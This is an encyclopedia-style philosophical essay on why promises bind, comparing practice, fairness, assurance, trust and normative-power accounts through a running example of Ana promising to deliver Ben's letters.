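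The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claim that promises could not exist without a practice from the claim that the practice makes them binding. Hobbes accepted only the second claim. He thought a person could make a promise without any convention, by signifying that he was transferring a right. But he also thought that where one party has to trust the other to perform later, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void until there is a common power to enforce it.

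Hume thought that people without a convention could not make promises at all, even if they could read each other's thoughts. He explained the wrong of breaking a promise, like any other wrong, by our moral sentiments, and the convention helps to explain our feelings about promises. But he does not seem to have derived the duty to keep them from a further duty to support useful practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 2021 paper by Cohon with a good statement of this reading.

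This makes Hume's theory less vulnerable to some of the objections below, but if Ana asks why she should heed a sentiment that her teachers and politicians encouraged, the theory explains little more than how she acquired it. Hume could reply that morality depends on sentiment, so there is nothing further to appeal to. Other readers put more weight on the purpose of the practice. Murphy (2025), who defends Hume's position, calls the account instrumentalist.

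Rawls's 1955 paper is most helpful on how a practice makes promises possible. He could separate the judge's question from the legislator's because he distinguished two views of rules. On the "summary" view, a rule is a rule of thumb, like advice on writing well, which a writer can ignore when she sees that it would spoil her sentence. On the "practice" view, the rules come first and define the actions that fall under them. Without the rules of baseball, a man can swing a bat, but he can't strike out. Once he has struck out, he can't stay at the plate just because another swing would please the crowd. If promising works like this, Ana can't reserve the right to do whatever looks best on Friday and still claim to have promised.

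This explains what Ana did on Tuesday, but not why she should follow the rules on Friday. Melenovsky (2017), in *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, notes that people can describe the rules of a practice without thinking anyone should obey them. Someone can explain how queueing works and still regard it as herd mentality. Some practices have had rules that nobody should have obeyed. American slaveholders may have believed they had a claim to the return of people who escaped, but they had no such claim. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, considers the argument that a convention can oblige someone only through a further obligation that does not depend on convention. A practice theorist who accepts this argument has to say what that further obligation is.

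### Fairness and free-riding

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's answer was the principle of fairness. A person must do her part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used its opportunities to further her own interests. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. The central rule of promising is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply.
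2. The practice which that rule defines is just. This depends partly on which excuses it allows, and on whether it counts only voluntary and deliberate promises.
3. Ana voluntarily made use of the practice when she promised to take the letters.
4. So fairness requires her to do her part, and under the rule her part is to take the letters.

Rawls called a promise made under the rules of a just practice "bona fide". His principle of fidelity, that people are to keep bona fide promises, states this conclusion in general form. He did not need a separate basic principle about promises.

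If Ana stayed away to sort books, she would be free-riding, which means taking the benefits of what other people do together without doing one's share. Ben handed over his letters instead of going to the post office because people where he lives trust promises. They trust them because a great many people have kept their promises when they would rather have done something else. Ana relied on that trust when she made her promise, so her share is to keep it even though she would rather not.

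The stranded traveller got her life out of promising, but it is less clear what Ana got, since she was doing Ben a favour. Following Rawls, Melenovsky holds that anyone who promises accepts the benefits of the practice, because she deliberately uses it as a reliable way to give assurance. This could apply to Ana, who wanted to help Ben and could do so in a way he could count on. But if she gained only the chance to be kind, it seems odd to base her duty on that gain.

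The condition about accepting benefits matters in cases other than promising. Robert Nozick imagined a neighbourhood where 365 people each spend one day a year running a public address system. One resident enjoys the broadcasts and even thinks them worth a day of his time, but he never agreed to take part. Nozick denied that the man must give up his day. Rawls can agree, because the man hears the broadcasts whether he wants to or not, so he hasn't accepted them. Promising doesn't raise this problem, because nobody makes a promise merely by living near people who do.

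Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, raises another objection. Language is also a useful convention, yet misusing a word is usually a mistake rather than a wrong. Even careless journalism, which may change how other people write, seems a much smaller offence than breaking a promise, including one whose breach will influence nobody. Melenovsky replies that speakers generally do better by following the rules of language themselves. With promises and queues, people benefit when others follow the rules but are often worse off when they follow the rules themselves, which makes free-riding possible. This reply works well for ordinary speech, though perhaps less well for a journalist who saves time by being careless.

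### A breach that nobody notices

Practice theorists sometimes say instead that breaking a promise is wrong because it damages the practice. In *The Normative Force of Promising*, Woods tests this with a case in which he promises a dying person to water an ugly plant twice a week. Nobody else knows about the promise. He never waters the plant, it dies, and he feels no guilt. The practice of promising is unaffected.

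A reviewer suggested to Woods that the breach might give the promise-breaker a habit of breaking promises. Woods answers that a single lapse would have to produce the habit, and the habit would then have to influence enough other people to weaken the practice. He finds this combination implausible, and he points out that people lie often and flagrantly but still communicate on the assumption that others are telling the truth. Melenovsky, who defends a practice account, also thinks a single breach rarely puts the general benefits of promising at risk. An appeal to damage therefore fails here for much the same reason Ross gave against the utilitarians.

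A person can act unfairly without causing damage. A passenger who rides a half-empty bus without a ticket does not make the bus late or bankrupt the company, but people object because everyone else paid. Likewise, if Ana broke her promise in secret, she would still be taking advantage of other people's restraint.

This makes the fairness account more backward-looking than it appears. Good results help explain why the practice deserves support, but whether Ana has a duty depends on whether she used the practice on Tuesday. On an account that appeals only to damage, a promise that she and Ben falsely remember must count the same as a real one. On Rawls's principle, Ana has the duty only if she actually promised, because otherwise she has not used the practice.

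### Whom a breach wrongs

Scanlon objected that practice accounts miss what matters most about the duty. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen 2011) quotes him contrasting the duty to keep a promise, which a person owes to a specific individual, with the duty to comply with a just institution that provides public goods. Ana should apologise to Ben, but if her fault is free-riding, the people she treats unfairly seem to be all those who keep their promises. Ben is only one of them, and a stranger who has kept much harder promises might have a better complaint.

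Melenovsky uses a pair of promises to show that the principle of fairness does not explain whom a broken promise wrongs. In one, I promise you that I will take you to the shop tomorrow. In the other, I promise your sister that I will take you. The trip is the same, and I free-ride equally if I fail to turn up, but I wrong you in the first case and your sister in the second. Similarly, if Ana had promised the delivery to Ben's sister instead of Ben, she would have had the same walk across town but would have owed it to his sister.

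Shiffrin thinks practice theorists are misled partly because they start with promises between strangers, such as Hume's farmers. In her main example, one person wants to move to a city if a friend comes too, but the friend is less keen. If the friend can only announce an intention to come, the first person will remain anxious, and trying to make the move more attractive may only increase the imbalance between them. A promise lets them settle the matter on more equal terms. Shiffrin argues that people need the power to promise in order to conduct close relationships decently, so the power can't depend on whether their society has developed a convention.

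Melenovsky answers with Hume's remark that the rules of justice are artificial but not arbitrary. If people need promises as badly as Shiffrin says, we would expect them to invent promising wherever they live together. This reasonably answers the worry about chance, but it does not explain why Ana would wrong Ben in particular.

### Getting from the practice back to Ben

Some defenders of the practice view, such as Murphy in "The Artificial Morality of Private Law" (2020), suggest that people are mistaken to think that a broken promise primarily wrongs the promisee. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace keep a duty that depends on the practice but concede that it does not explain the wrong to the promisee, so they add a separate duty about his expectations. Others have tried to derive the whole duty from the practice.

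Woods holds that anyone who breaks a promise becomes liable to blame under the rules of the practice, and that people have a reason to keep their promises because they want to avoid this liability. Under the same rules, it is normally the promisee who may blame the promisor, and if he lets her off, others may no longer penalise her. Ana's reason to go therefore concerns Ben in particular. She has this reason even if nobody would find out that she broke her promise, because she can be liable to blame without ever being blamed. The account's weak point is its reliance on the desire to avoid liability. Woods thinks most people have a general wish not to be blameworthy to anyone, though he admits that a full defence of this needs more work. A shameless promisor who lacked the wish would have no promissory reason to act, yet most people would consider her just as bound as anyone else.

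Melenovsky begins with reciprocity. Rawls took his principle from Hart, who had written that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Melenovsky thinks the usual version keeps only the duty of people who benefit from a practice to contribute to it. He adds that people who contribute have a claim to the practice's benefits, and that the rules determine what those benefits are. He calls this the principle of legitimate expectations. An expectation is "legitimate" if the rules license it, even if it is unlikely to be met. For example, someone in a queue is entitled to expect a notorious queue-jumper to wait his turn.

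This seems at first to give everyone who keeps promises a claim to have Ben's letters delivered, since they have all contributed. Melenovsky answers by distinguishing two benefits. The general benefit of promising is that people have a way to assure one another. The specific benefit of Ana's promise is being able to rely on her for this errand, and the rules give that only to Ben, because only he can release her. Under the rules, his sister cannot count on the letters, even though they are addressed to her, because Ben might ring on Thursday and cancel. A stranger has a claim that Ana follow the rules of promising, but not that she take the letters. Melenovsky accepts this weaker claim and thinks people rarely notice it because the practice is so secure.

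The proposal explains why Ana owes the errand to Ben and why his power to release her matters. But it makes his claim depend on his own record. If Ben breaks his promises whenever it suits him, he has contributed little or nothing to the practice, and Ana could apparently go to the sale without violating any claim of his. Most people would say that she still owes him the errand. A similar problem arises when a father promises to take his small daughter to the zoo and she has never made a promise herself. One could treat the child as a future contributor, but that wouldn't explain Ben's claim.

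Shiffrin suggests another way to connect the practice with the promisee. If people have a duty to create a practice of promising because they need it to treat one another decently, they would owe that duty to the people they actually deal with. Breaking a promise would then disrespect the promisee's claims as well as take advantage of a useful convention. Once practice theorists say this, she thinks, little remains in dispute. Melenovsky disagrees, partly because his own account can explain property and queues in the same way as promises, and partly because Shiffrin's side still has to say why people should keep promises. But if Shiffrin is right about where the duty to create the practice comes from, the practice is only the means by which Ana came to owe Ben something, and the reason she owes it to him would depend on how she is allowed to treat him.

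## Expectation, reliance and trust as the source of the duty

On the expectation account, Ana would wrong Ben directly by staying away, because she led him to count on his letters reaching his sister. She owes the duty to Ben himself, so there is no need to explain how a duty to everyone else who keeps promises becomes a duty to him.

Scanlon argued for the account with cases that involve no promise, or no practice of promising. Pomona College's course notes describe these as cases where one person gets another to do something by making him believe, falsely, that he will get something he wants in return. Liberman discusses a version with strangers on opposite banks of a river who share no practice at all. Most people would think it wrong for one stranger to cheat the other, and the reason cannot be that the cheat broke the rules of a practice.

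But these cheats mislead people, whereas Ana meant to go when she spoke on Tuesday. To explain why she must still go on Friday, Scanlon needed a principle about what people must do after sincerely giving an assurance.

### Scanlon's Principle F

He called it Principle F, or the principle of fidelity. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes it in full. Applied to Ana and Ben, it has six conditions:

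1. Ana freely and deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will take the letters unless he agrees to her not taking them.
2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She acts in order to give him that assurance, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
4. Ben knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Ana intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Ben knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

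If all six conditions hold, Ana must take the letters unless she has some special justification for not doing so or Ben consents to her staying away.

The first condition explains why the speaker owed nothing to Ross's foreigner, who mistook an idiom for a promise. The speaker had not set out to make him expect anything. The second rules out threats. *Promises and Trust* (Friedrich and Southwood, 2011) gives the example of a mafia boss who promises an informant that he will regret talking. The third rules out casual remarks. The last three ensure that the reassurance is given openly. If Ana had secretly left a bus ticket where Ben would find it, he might have felt just as sure that she was going, but he would not have known that she was trying to reassure him.

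The principle includes Ben's power to release Ana. Scanlon's list of special justifications covers emergencies and threats, among other things, but not the chance to do slightly more good elsewhere. Ana also can't normally escape the duty by warning Ben in good time or compensating him afterwards. This gives Scanlon an easier answer to Ross than Sidgwick had, because on his account Ana's duty does not depend on weighing Ben's disappointment against the good she could do at the book sale.

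### Why nobody could reasonably reject it

As a contractualist, Scanlon tests a moral principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, summarises Scanlon's case for Principle F. Potential promisees have no reason to reject it, because it secures the assurance they want. Potential promisors have no reason to either, because they sometimes want to be able to give assurance and bind themselves.

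Comparing Principle F with a weaker and a stronger rule makes the argument easier to judge. Suppose a weaker rule required Ana only to warn Ben if she changed her mind. He would have to keep some stamps in the house and wonder whether she was about to ring, although he wanted to stop thinking about the letters. He could reasonably object to such a rule. Ana could object to a stronger rule that bound her whenever somebody counted on her, because then she could hardly mention her plans without losing the freedom to change them. Principle F binds her only if she chooses to reassure someone who wants reassurance, and she can avoid the duty by adding that she may change her mind.

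Lewinsohn doubts that this way out is as easy as it looks. People sometimes want to sincerely reassure a worried person without taking on a duty and without awkwardly announcing that they aren't taking one on. Saying "Don't worry, I'll be there, but I owe you nothing" would do little to comfort the person. If people have a strong enough interest in giving this sort of reassurance, they can reasonably reject Principle F.

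### Three things a promisee might do

In Scanlon's version of the account, Ben must want to be sure that the letters will arrive and must come to expect that they will. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced assurance with reliance. Roth (2016) quotes her definition in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*. Under that definition, someone gives her word that a thing is true only if she asserts it to another person, thereby invites him to rely on its truth, and he receives and accepts the invitation. Relying on Ana means making plans on the basis that she will go. Ben need not have lost anything by relying on her, since Thomson's definition requires only that he accept the invitation.

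Friedrich and Southwood think that a promisor invites the promisee to trust her. To trust Ana to take the letters, Ben must have some faith in her character, at least where this errand is concerned, and the errand must matter to him. If he expects her to go only because she is afraid of him, he may be certain that she will go, but he doesn't trust her. On their view, Ana acquires the duty when Ben accepts the invitation, or at least does not reject it, and she would break that duty by betraying the trust she invited.

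The three versions often agree, because someone who makes an ordinary promise does all of these things at once. They come apart in the following variations, which resemble Friedrich and Southwood's own examples:

- **The dentist.** Ben is fretting about his letters. To calm him, Ana explains that she has a dentist's appointment next door to his sister on Friday and means to drop them in. He believes her. She is telling him her plans, and does not invite him to rely on them or to have faith in her.
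- **The fee.** Ben's sister has offered Ana a good fee for bringing the letters. Ana tells Ben this and says that he can plan on it, and he agrees. Both of them are thinking only of the money.
- **The last chance.** Ana has let Ben down before. She asks him to trust her this once, and he agrees to give her a last chance, but he doubts that she will go and posts copies as well.

| Case | Assurance | Reliance | Trust |
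|---|---|---|---|
| The dentist | duty | no duty | no duty |
| The fee | duty | duty | no duty |
| The last chance | no duty | no duty | duty |

The dentist case is difficult for the assurance view. If the dentist cancels, Ana should probably let Ben know, but it seems too much to say she must cross town anyway. The last-chance case is difficult for both the assurance and reliance views, since Ana made a promise and Ben accepted it, whatever he expected.

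The trust view does less well with the fee. Friedrich and Southwood compare two felons on death row who each invite the other to rely on him for an escape. They think that if one pulls out in good time, before the other has acted on the plan, his obligation to go through with it is dissolved. They may be right about the felons, but people in business often make promises without caring about each other's character, and they don't think timely notice cancels them. Friedrich and Southwood accept that promising would be pointless or impossible between people who openly cared only about themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what Ana owes Ben when both are ordinary people thinking about money.

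### Promises, warnings and plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Joseph Raz and others that accounts of this kind erase the distinction between promising and other ways of producing expectations, such as advising and warning. Suppose Ana warns Ben that she will be practising the drums on Sunday evening, so he spends the evening at the library, and she then decides not to play. He has wasted a trip, but she has not wronged him. Nor does she wrong him if she tells him she will probably forget his birthday and then remembers it.

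Principle F can deal with both examples, because Ben did not want to be assured of either thing. Statements of intention are harder for it to deal with. In van Roojen's *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, a man says that he is going to the hardware store, then realises halfway there that it does not stock the parts he needs. He can obviously go somewhere else. Van Roojen explains that the listener probably did not want assurance about the hardware store, and that the speaker was not trying to give it. If the speaker was trying to, he may have incurred a duty, but he still has not promised, because a promisor gives assurance by getting the other person to see that it would now be wrong for the promisor not to follow through.

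So van Roojen distinguishes promises from other assurances but allows that the others may bind too. Lewinsohn thinks those other assurances do not bind. In his main example, a father fears that his son Jacob will enlist in a war. Instead of promising not to, Jacob reassures him by listing his reasons for staying at home, including his country's conduct of the war, his shin splints, and his plans to go to university with the love of his life and campaign for pacifism. Then the relationship ends, the enemy turns out to be worse than Jacob thought, a friend dies in the fighting, and he hears of boots that would protect his legs. He decides to enlist, and is relieved that he never promised not to.

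Jacob seems to have met all the conditions of Principle F, yet he does not owe it to his father to stay at home. It does not help to say that he assured his father only that he would not enlist unless his reasons changed. He was trying to stop his father worrying, and for that his father had to believe that he would not enlist at all. Limiting the duty in this way would also undermine ordinary promises. Anyone who relies on a promise assumes that the promisor will keep her word. If every such background assumption limited the duty, Ana would have to take the letters only if she kept her promise, so she would have no duty to take them.

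A defender of Scanlon can look instead to the words "unless he agrees" in the first condition. Lewinsohn considers four accounts of what Ana must lead Ben to expect:

- that she will take the letters
- that either she will take them or he will agree to her not taking them
- that if she does not take them, he will have agreed to it
- that she will take them, even if her own reasons for going disappear, unless he agrees to her not doing so

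The last is the closest to what a promise normally conveys, and Jacob's list of reasons does not satisfy it. Lewinsohn therefore adds the case of Jonah, an observant Jew whose father fears that he will choose a secular college over a religious one. Jonah says that he prefers the religious college, and that in any case a respected rabbi has ruled that nobody may attend a secular one without their parents' consent. His father now expects him not to attend the secular college without permission, even if his preferences change. The rabbi turns out to be wrong about the law, Jonah's preferences do change, and he enrols at the secular college. He has broken no promise and, Lewinsohn thinks, violated no duty to his father.

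To exclude this case, the principle would have to specify that Ben expects Ana to go because of the promise she is making. But then it would amount to little more than the claim that people must keep their promises. A defender could still insist that Jacob and Jonah owe their fathers something. They probably do owe them a warning before they act, but Principle F requires much more than that.

Friedrich and Southwood can answer more directly. They separate trusting what a person tells you from trusting her to act well. A woman who mentions that she is going to Sweden in May invites only the first kind of trust, and Jacob's shin splints are no evidence about his character. To invite the second kind, a speaker must license the listener to have faith in her character and to hold her to certain standards. This distinguishes promises from plans. But if Ana licenses Ben to hold her to the errand,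 she seems simply to have given him a right to it, and it is unclear how much the trust adds.

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, treats that right as central because he thinks promisees want authority over what the promisor does. Mason (2005), in *We Make No Promises*, by contrast, accepts the loss of the distinction. She holds that "I promise" only adds emphasis and creates no extra obligation. On her view, promises are one way among others of inducing trust, and breaking one does the same kind of harm as misleading someone by a lie. Her view is consistent, but it makes it hard to see why Jacob should be so relieved that he never promised. It also fits a lying promise better than Ana's, because she told Ben the truth about her intentions on Tuesday. If she goes to the sale, her fault must lie in what she does on Friday.

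### The circularity objection

Suppose Ana has no other reason to cross town. Passi has a similar example about selling a horse. A seller who needs the money, and has turned away five other buyers, can explain why he will go through with the sale. Someone without such reasons can only say "I promise", and that is often when people ask for promises. The objection to Principle F then runs as follows:

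1. Ben has reason to expect Ana to take the letters only if she has a duty to take them, because nothing else would make her go.
2. Under Principle F, she has this duty only if Ben expects her to take them.
3. So Ben has reason to expect it only if he already expects it.
4. An expectation cannot supply its own first reason. If Ben thinks clearly he will not form it, and Ana's promise will not bind her.

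The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the charge back to writers before Scanlon, including H. A. Prichard and G. J. Warnock. In *Scanlon on Promising*, Pratt (2001) argues that a logical impasse defeats every theory that treats breaking a promise as one case of disappointing people's expectations.

The difficulty is Ben's grounds for his expectation. Van Roojen points out that the order of events does not cause it, because Ben could form the expectation at the very moment Ana acquires the duty. If he is gullible enough to believe her for no reason, the principle applies and she is bound, but a theory of promising should not depend on promisees making mistakes. Wallace and Kolodny (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, ask whether the duty would survive if both people understood exactly what it was based on.

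The trust view is less vulnerable to this objection. Friedrich and Southwood allow that Ben might accept Ana's invitation without yet believing that she will go. His acceptance then binds her, which gives him a reason to believe that she will go. But this means Ben's expectation no longer explains the duty, because Ana's invitation and his acceptance have already created it.

### Starting from a weak expectation

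Scanlon's reply, as Roth summarises it, appeals to other moral principles. Even without Principle F, it is wrong to lead someone to believe that you will do something when you don't intend to. So if Ben thinks Ana is decent, he can infer from her words that she intends to take the letters, which gives him a reason to expect that she will. Principle F then applies and strengthens the expectation.

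Wallace and Kolodny answer that Ana's intention is too weak to support an expectation unless she also has a weighty reason to carry it out. The other principles forbid her to create a false expectation on Tuesday but do not require her to live up to a sincere one on Friday. So once the sale comes up, they give her no reason to stick to her plan, and Ben can foresee this.

This shows that Ben cannot be sure of her, but he may still have some reason to expect the letters, because people often do what they sincerely say they will do. Van Roojen's reply starts from this point. He compares promising to a journey, before mobile phones were common, on which he drove a removal truck and his partner, Jennifer, followed in a car. When they lost each other, each decided that it made sense to ring his parents, with whom they had just been staying, and they rang about five minutes apart. Each call was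 sensible only if the other person could be expected to call too. Thomas Schelling found the same pattern when he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and they had good reason to choose it only because others did too.

Van Roojen thinks Ana and Ben can reason in the same way. She tells him she intends to go, and ordinary honesty gives him some reason to believe it. If Principle F covers partial confidence as well as full belief, she then has some duty to go. That duty gives him more reason to expect her, which strengthens the duty. They need not go through these steps one at a time, because both can see where the reasoning leads.

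He gives no figures, but a simple model shows what the reasoning needs. Let *a* be the chance that Ana would go if Principle F had no hold on her, and let *b* be the amount by which the principle would raise that chance if Ben were completely confident. If its influence is proportional to his actual confidence *c*, then his confidence is stable when

*c* = *a* + *bc*, which gives *c* = *a* / (1 − *b*).

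Suppose *a* is 0.5. If Ana is conscientious and *b* is 0.45, Ben's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.725, then to about 0.83, and settles at about 0.91. If she is careless and *b* is 0.1, it settles at about 0.56. The circularity objection describes the case in which *a* is 0. As long as *b* is less than 1, the only stable value of *c* is then 0, so the promise gives Ben no confidence. Both sides can therefore agree that Ben needs an initial reason for confidence. Van Roojen thinks an honest statement of intention is enough, while Wallace and Kolodny think Ben needs to know of an independent duty.

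Van Roojen's comparison is limited because two people trying to meet at Grand Central still want to meet when they get there, whereas by Friday Ana would rather be at the sale. In her case the reasoning depends entirely on her concern for the duty, so Ben can be assured only if he already knows that she takes such duties seriously.

### Letting Ben settle the matter

If *a* is 0 and *b* is exactly 1, any degree of confidence is self-confirming. Ben could then become certain that Ana will go just by deciding to be certain, and he would be right. Wallace and Kolodny follow Pratt in rejecting this solution. They argue that people cannot form beliefs at will, and that if Ben willed himself to believe Ana will go, she would not have led him to that belief, whereas Principle F requires her to lead him to it.

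Roth thinks Ben can do something very similar by accepting the promise. On Roth's view, Ben then intends that Ana take the letters, and tells her so. Many philosophers of action hold that anyone who intends to do something thereby believes they will do it. This belief does not normally come from evidence: a man who has decided to go shopping doesn't infer from the street he is on that he is going to the supermarket. If Ben can intend Ana's errand in this way, he expects it as soon as he accepts, and Principle F applies. Ana has led him to expect it by making an attractive offer, and he forms the expectation voluntarily by accepting.

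Roth gives an example of how one person can intend another's act, though the idea sounds odd. A friend chooses the restaurant on his birthday and sends a message with his choice, and the other person sets off, acting on the friend's decision. Ben's decision can settle what Ana does in the same way, because she has invited him to decide and she cares about her obligations.

The proposal describes well what it is like to accept a promise. Its weak point is that Ben can settle the matter only if Ana will treat his acceptance as binding, and under Principle F his acceptance binds her only through the expectation that comes with it. Roth can reply that this is no worse than a person's confidence in her own plans, which she carries out largely because she has made them. But that reply depends on the premise that intending something involves believing it will happen, which philosophers such as Michael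 Bratman and Donald Davidson deny.

Roth also accepts that a friend cannot make a genuine promise if he is so unreliable that nobody can expect him to do what he says. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against the circularity charge but rejects consequences of this kind. He thinks some people whom the theory excludes can clearly make binding promises, so he revises the theory.

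### A first reason from the practice

Wallace and Kolodny let the practice of promising supply the first reason. In Ana's case, their explanation has four steps:

1. Ana uses a just practice when she makes her promise, and fairness requires her not to exploit it. She therefore has a duty to take the letters, whatever Ben expects.
2. Ben knows this, so he has a reason to expect her to take them.
3. Ana has now deliberately given him an assurance that he wanted, so Principle F applies.
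4. She therefore has a further duty to take the letters, which she owes to Ben himself.

This removes the circularity, because the first duty does not depend on Ben's expectation. It also fixes the main weakness of the pure practice view, because on this account Ana wrongs Ben in particular if she stays away.

Van Roojen objects that the first step needs a practice that already exists. Nobody can free-ride on a practice of promising before there is one, so the first promisors had no such duty. They must have kept their word because they wrongly thought they were bound, and promises began to bind only after enough people had made this mistake. Hume's farmers suggest an alternative, since they started keeping their word out of self-interest and not by mistake. But Wallace and Kolodny describe the practice as one in which people signal that they recognise a moral obligation to be faithful, which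 makes it harder to say that the practice grew out of purely selfish exchanges.

Passi challenges them with promises that meet only some of the conditions of Principle F. For example, Kathi is a law student who wants to become a magistrate but cannot afford the two years of preparation. Her aunt, a distinguished legal scholar, promises to help her prepare. Kathi sees no use for the help and does not want the assurance, but her aunt insists and she accepts. Six months later, Kathi unexpectedly wins a scholarship and calls her aunt to say she is ready to start.

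Since Kathi did not want assurance when her aunt made the promise, the second condition of Principle F fails and only the duty of fairness remains. Her aunt would then owe the help to everyone who keeps promises, and no more to Kathi than to the others. Passi thinks the aunt owes it to Kathi, who accepted the promise and can now hold her to it.

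## The act of promising as itself the reason

Kathi's aunt seems to owe her the help simply because she promised it and Kathi accepted. Ross thought promises normally bind this way, and that an ordinary person who keeps a promise is right to think more about the past than about the future.

### Fidelity as a basic duty

Ross called the duty to keep promises a duty of fidelity, and did not derive it from any other duty. He also applied it to what he called implicit promises, such as the undertaking not to lie that people make when they enter a conversation or write a book that purports to be history.

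Ross's main reason for treating fidelity as basic was that people are related to one another in several morally important ways. He complained that on G. E. Moore's consequentialist view, other people matter to us only as possible beneficiaries of what we do. They may also be our promisees, creditors or children, and he thought each of these relations creates a separate duty. He imagined someone who could do exactly as much good by keeping a promise as by helping a person to whom he had promised nothing. Moore's view lets him do either, but Ross had no hesitation in saying that he should keep the promise. This is easier to accept than Ross's example in which keeping a promise produces 1,000 units of good and breaking it produces 1,001, because here keeping the promise sacrifices no good. But it also proves less, because even a very weak reason can break a tie.

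H. A. Prichard said much the same about debts. He held, according to Hurka's *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2014), that we ought to pay a debt because we incurred it, and not, or not only, because of any good that will result. Prichard tested a proposed reason by asking whether it is what leads us to recognise the duty. He thought Kant's first principle also failed this test, since nobody could suppose that the reason for doing something is that everyone could do it.

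Ross found it self-evident that making a promise gives someone else a moral claim on us. He admitted that he could not prove this to readers who doubted it, and could only ask them to reflect again. Most readers will agree with him that promises bind, as do Scanlon and Rawls. But it is much less clear that anyone can learn by reflection that there is no further explanation of why they bind.

### How an act could create a duty

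Prichard himself wanted a further explanation. Prichard (2002), in *The Obligation to Keep a Promise*, starts from the thought that an obligation does not seem to be something people can create directly. They have to create something else, which then obliges them, as a couple who have a child acquire duties because there is now a child to look after. Prichard considered whether a promisor does this by creating an expectation in the promisee or a resolve in themselves, and rejected both. He settled on a prior general promise as the explanation. On this view Ana was already committed, in some sense, to doing what she says when she uses words like "I promise", and on Tuesday she used them about the letters.

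This only moves the problem, because the general promise must bind her too, and there is no earlier one to make it do so.

### Promising as the use of a power

Joseph Raz first argued in 1972 that a promisor exercises a normative power. Murphy traces this idea to legal theory in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined a legal power as the ability to change one's own or another person's legal situation. For example, a seller who makes an offer gives the buyer the power to bind them both by accepting it.

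Raz thought this definition was too broad. A man who assaults someone changes his legal situation, and so does a man who moves house, but neither is exercising a legal power. For Raz, an act exercises a legal power only if the law attaches consequences to it in order to let people bring about those consequences when they choose. The law recognises signed wills for this reason, so that people can decide who gets their property, but it makes assailants liable for other reasons.

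Raz generalised this to all norms. On his definition, slightly simplified, an act is the exercise of a normative power only if the reason it changes what people must or may do is that it is desirable for people to be able to make such changes by such acts when they want to. Ana exercises such a power when she promises to take Ben's letters, but not when she scratches his car, although the scratch also gives her a duty, to repair it. Raz writes that promises are "binding because it is desirable to make it possible for people to bind themselves".

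Older writers had held similar views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought that a promisor binds himself by an act of will. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, argued that natural law requires people to keep promises because they needed some way to oblige themselves. Hart also described promising as a power, but he thought people had it only where accepted social rules conferred it. Raz dropped that condition and held that two people could bind themselves to each other even if their society had no practice of promising.

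### Reasons not to act on other reasons

Raz also held that a promise gives the promisor two kinds of reason. Ana gets an ordinary reason to take the letters, which counts in favour of going, and what he called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. She could do slightly more good at the book sale, which is a good reason to be there, but because she has promised, she should not act on it.

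One of Raz's examples shows the exclusionary part by itself. Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. If an expensive school would force Colin to stay in his job and give up the book he wants to write, that would be a real loss to him. His promise requires him to leave that loss out of the decision, though it doesn't commit him to any particular school.

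Ross's multiplier n, by contrast, treats a promise as extra weight. Suppose n is 2 again, the letters are worth 10 units of good, and the sale is worth 11. Ana should take the letters, because twice 10 is more than 11. If the sale is worth 25, she should go to the sale. On Raz's view, the answer depends on whether her promise excludes the kind of reason she has for going to the sale, not on the number alone. If her promise does exclude it, making the sale somewhat more attractive changes nothing. A neighbour's medical emergency would still count, because no ordinary promise excludes it.

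This fits how conscientious people behave. Someone who has agreed to go on holiday with a friend and then gets a more tempting invitation usually regards the question as closed, rather than comparing the two trips and finding that the promise narrowly wins. But it is hard to say which reasons a promise excludes. If it excludes only those too weak to justify breaking it, Ana still has to assess their strength, and Raz's view becomes hard to distinguish from Ross's. Raz can reply that she may think about the sale as much as she likes, provided she does not act on what she finds, though he still has to explain what separates the excluded reasons from the rest.

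### Willing a duty into being

Philosophers call this version of Hume's puzzle the bootstrapping objection. Ana seems no more able to give herself a duty by declaring it than to lift herself off the ground by pulling on her own bootstraps.

A defender of normative powers can answer that Ana's will alone does not create her obligation. Under a principle already in force on Monday, people who communicate an intention to bind themselves are bound. On Tuesday Ana met that principle's condition, just as she would have met the condition of a different principle by scratching the car. This removes the appearance of magic, but one can still ask why anyone should accept the principle.

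Shiffrin thinks the puzzle is exaggerated, because consent works the same way. When someone tells a workman he may come into her flat, she turns what would have been a trespass into an ordinary visit merely by communicating her will. Few people find this mysterious. Shiffrin argues that autonomy without the power to consent would be hopelessly isolating, since nobody could share a home or let a dentist touch them.

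Murphy denies that the cases are alike. A right over one's home is a right to decide who comes in, so consent is part of that right and not an additional power. Consent is also revocable. The workman must leave if his host changes her mind, but Ana cannot free herself from her promise by changing hers. Shiffrin accepts this second difference but thinks, rightly it seems, that it does not affect whether words alone can change what people owe each other. Murphy's first point is stronger, though a power theorist can try to apply the same reasoning to promises. Ana had the right to decide how to spend her Friday afternoon, and by promising she gave one decision about it to Ben. This reply depends on whether she can give away a decision permanently, as she could a book.

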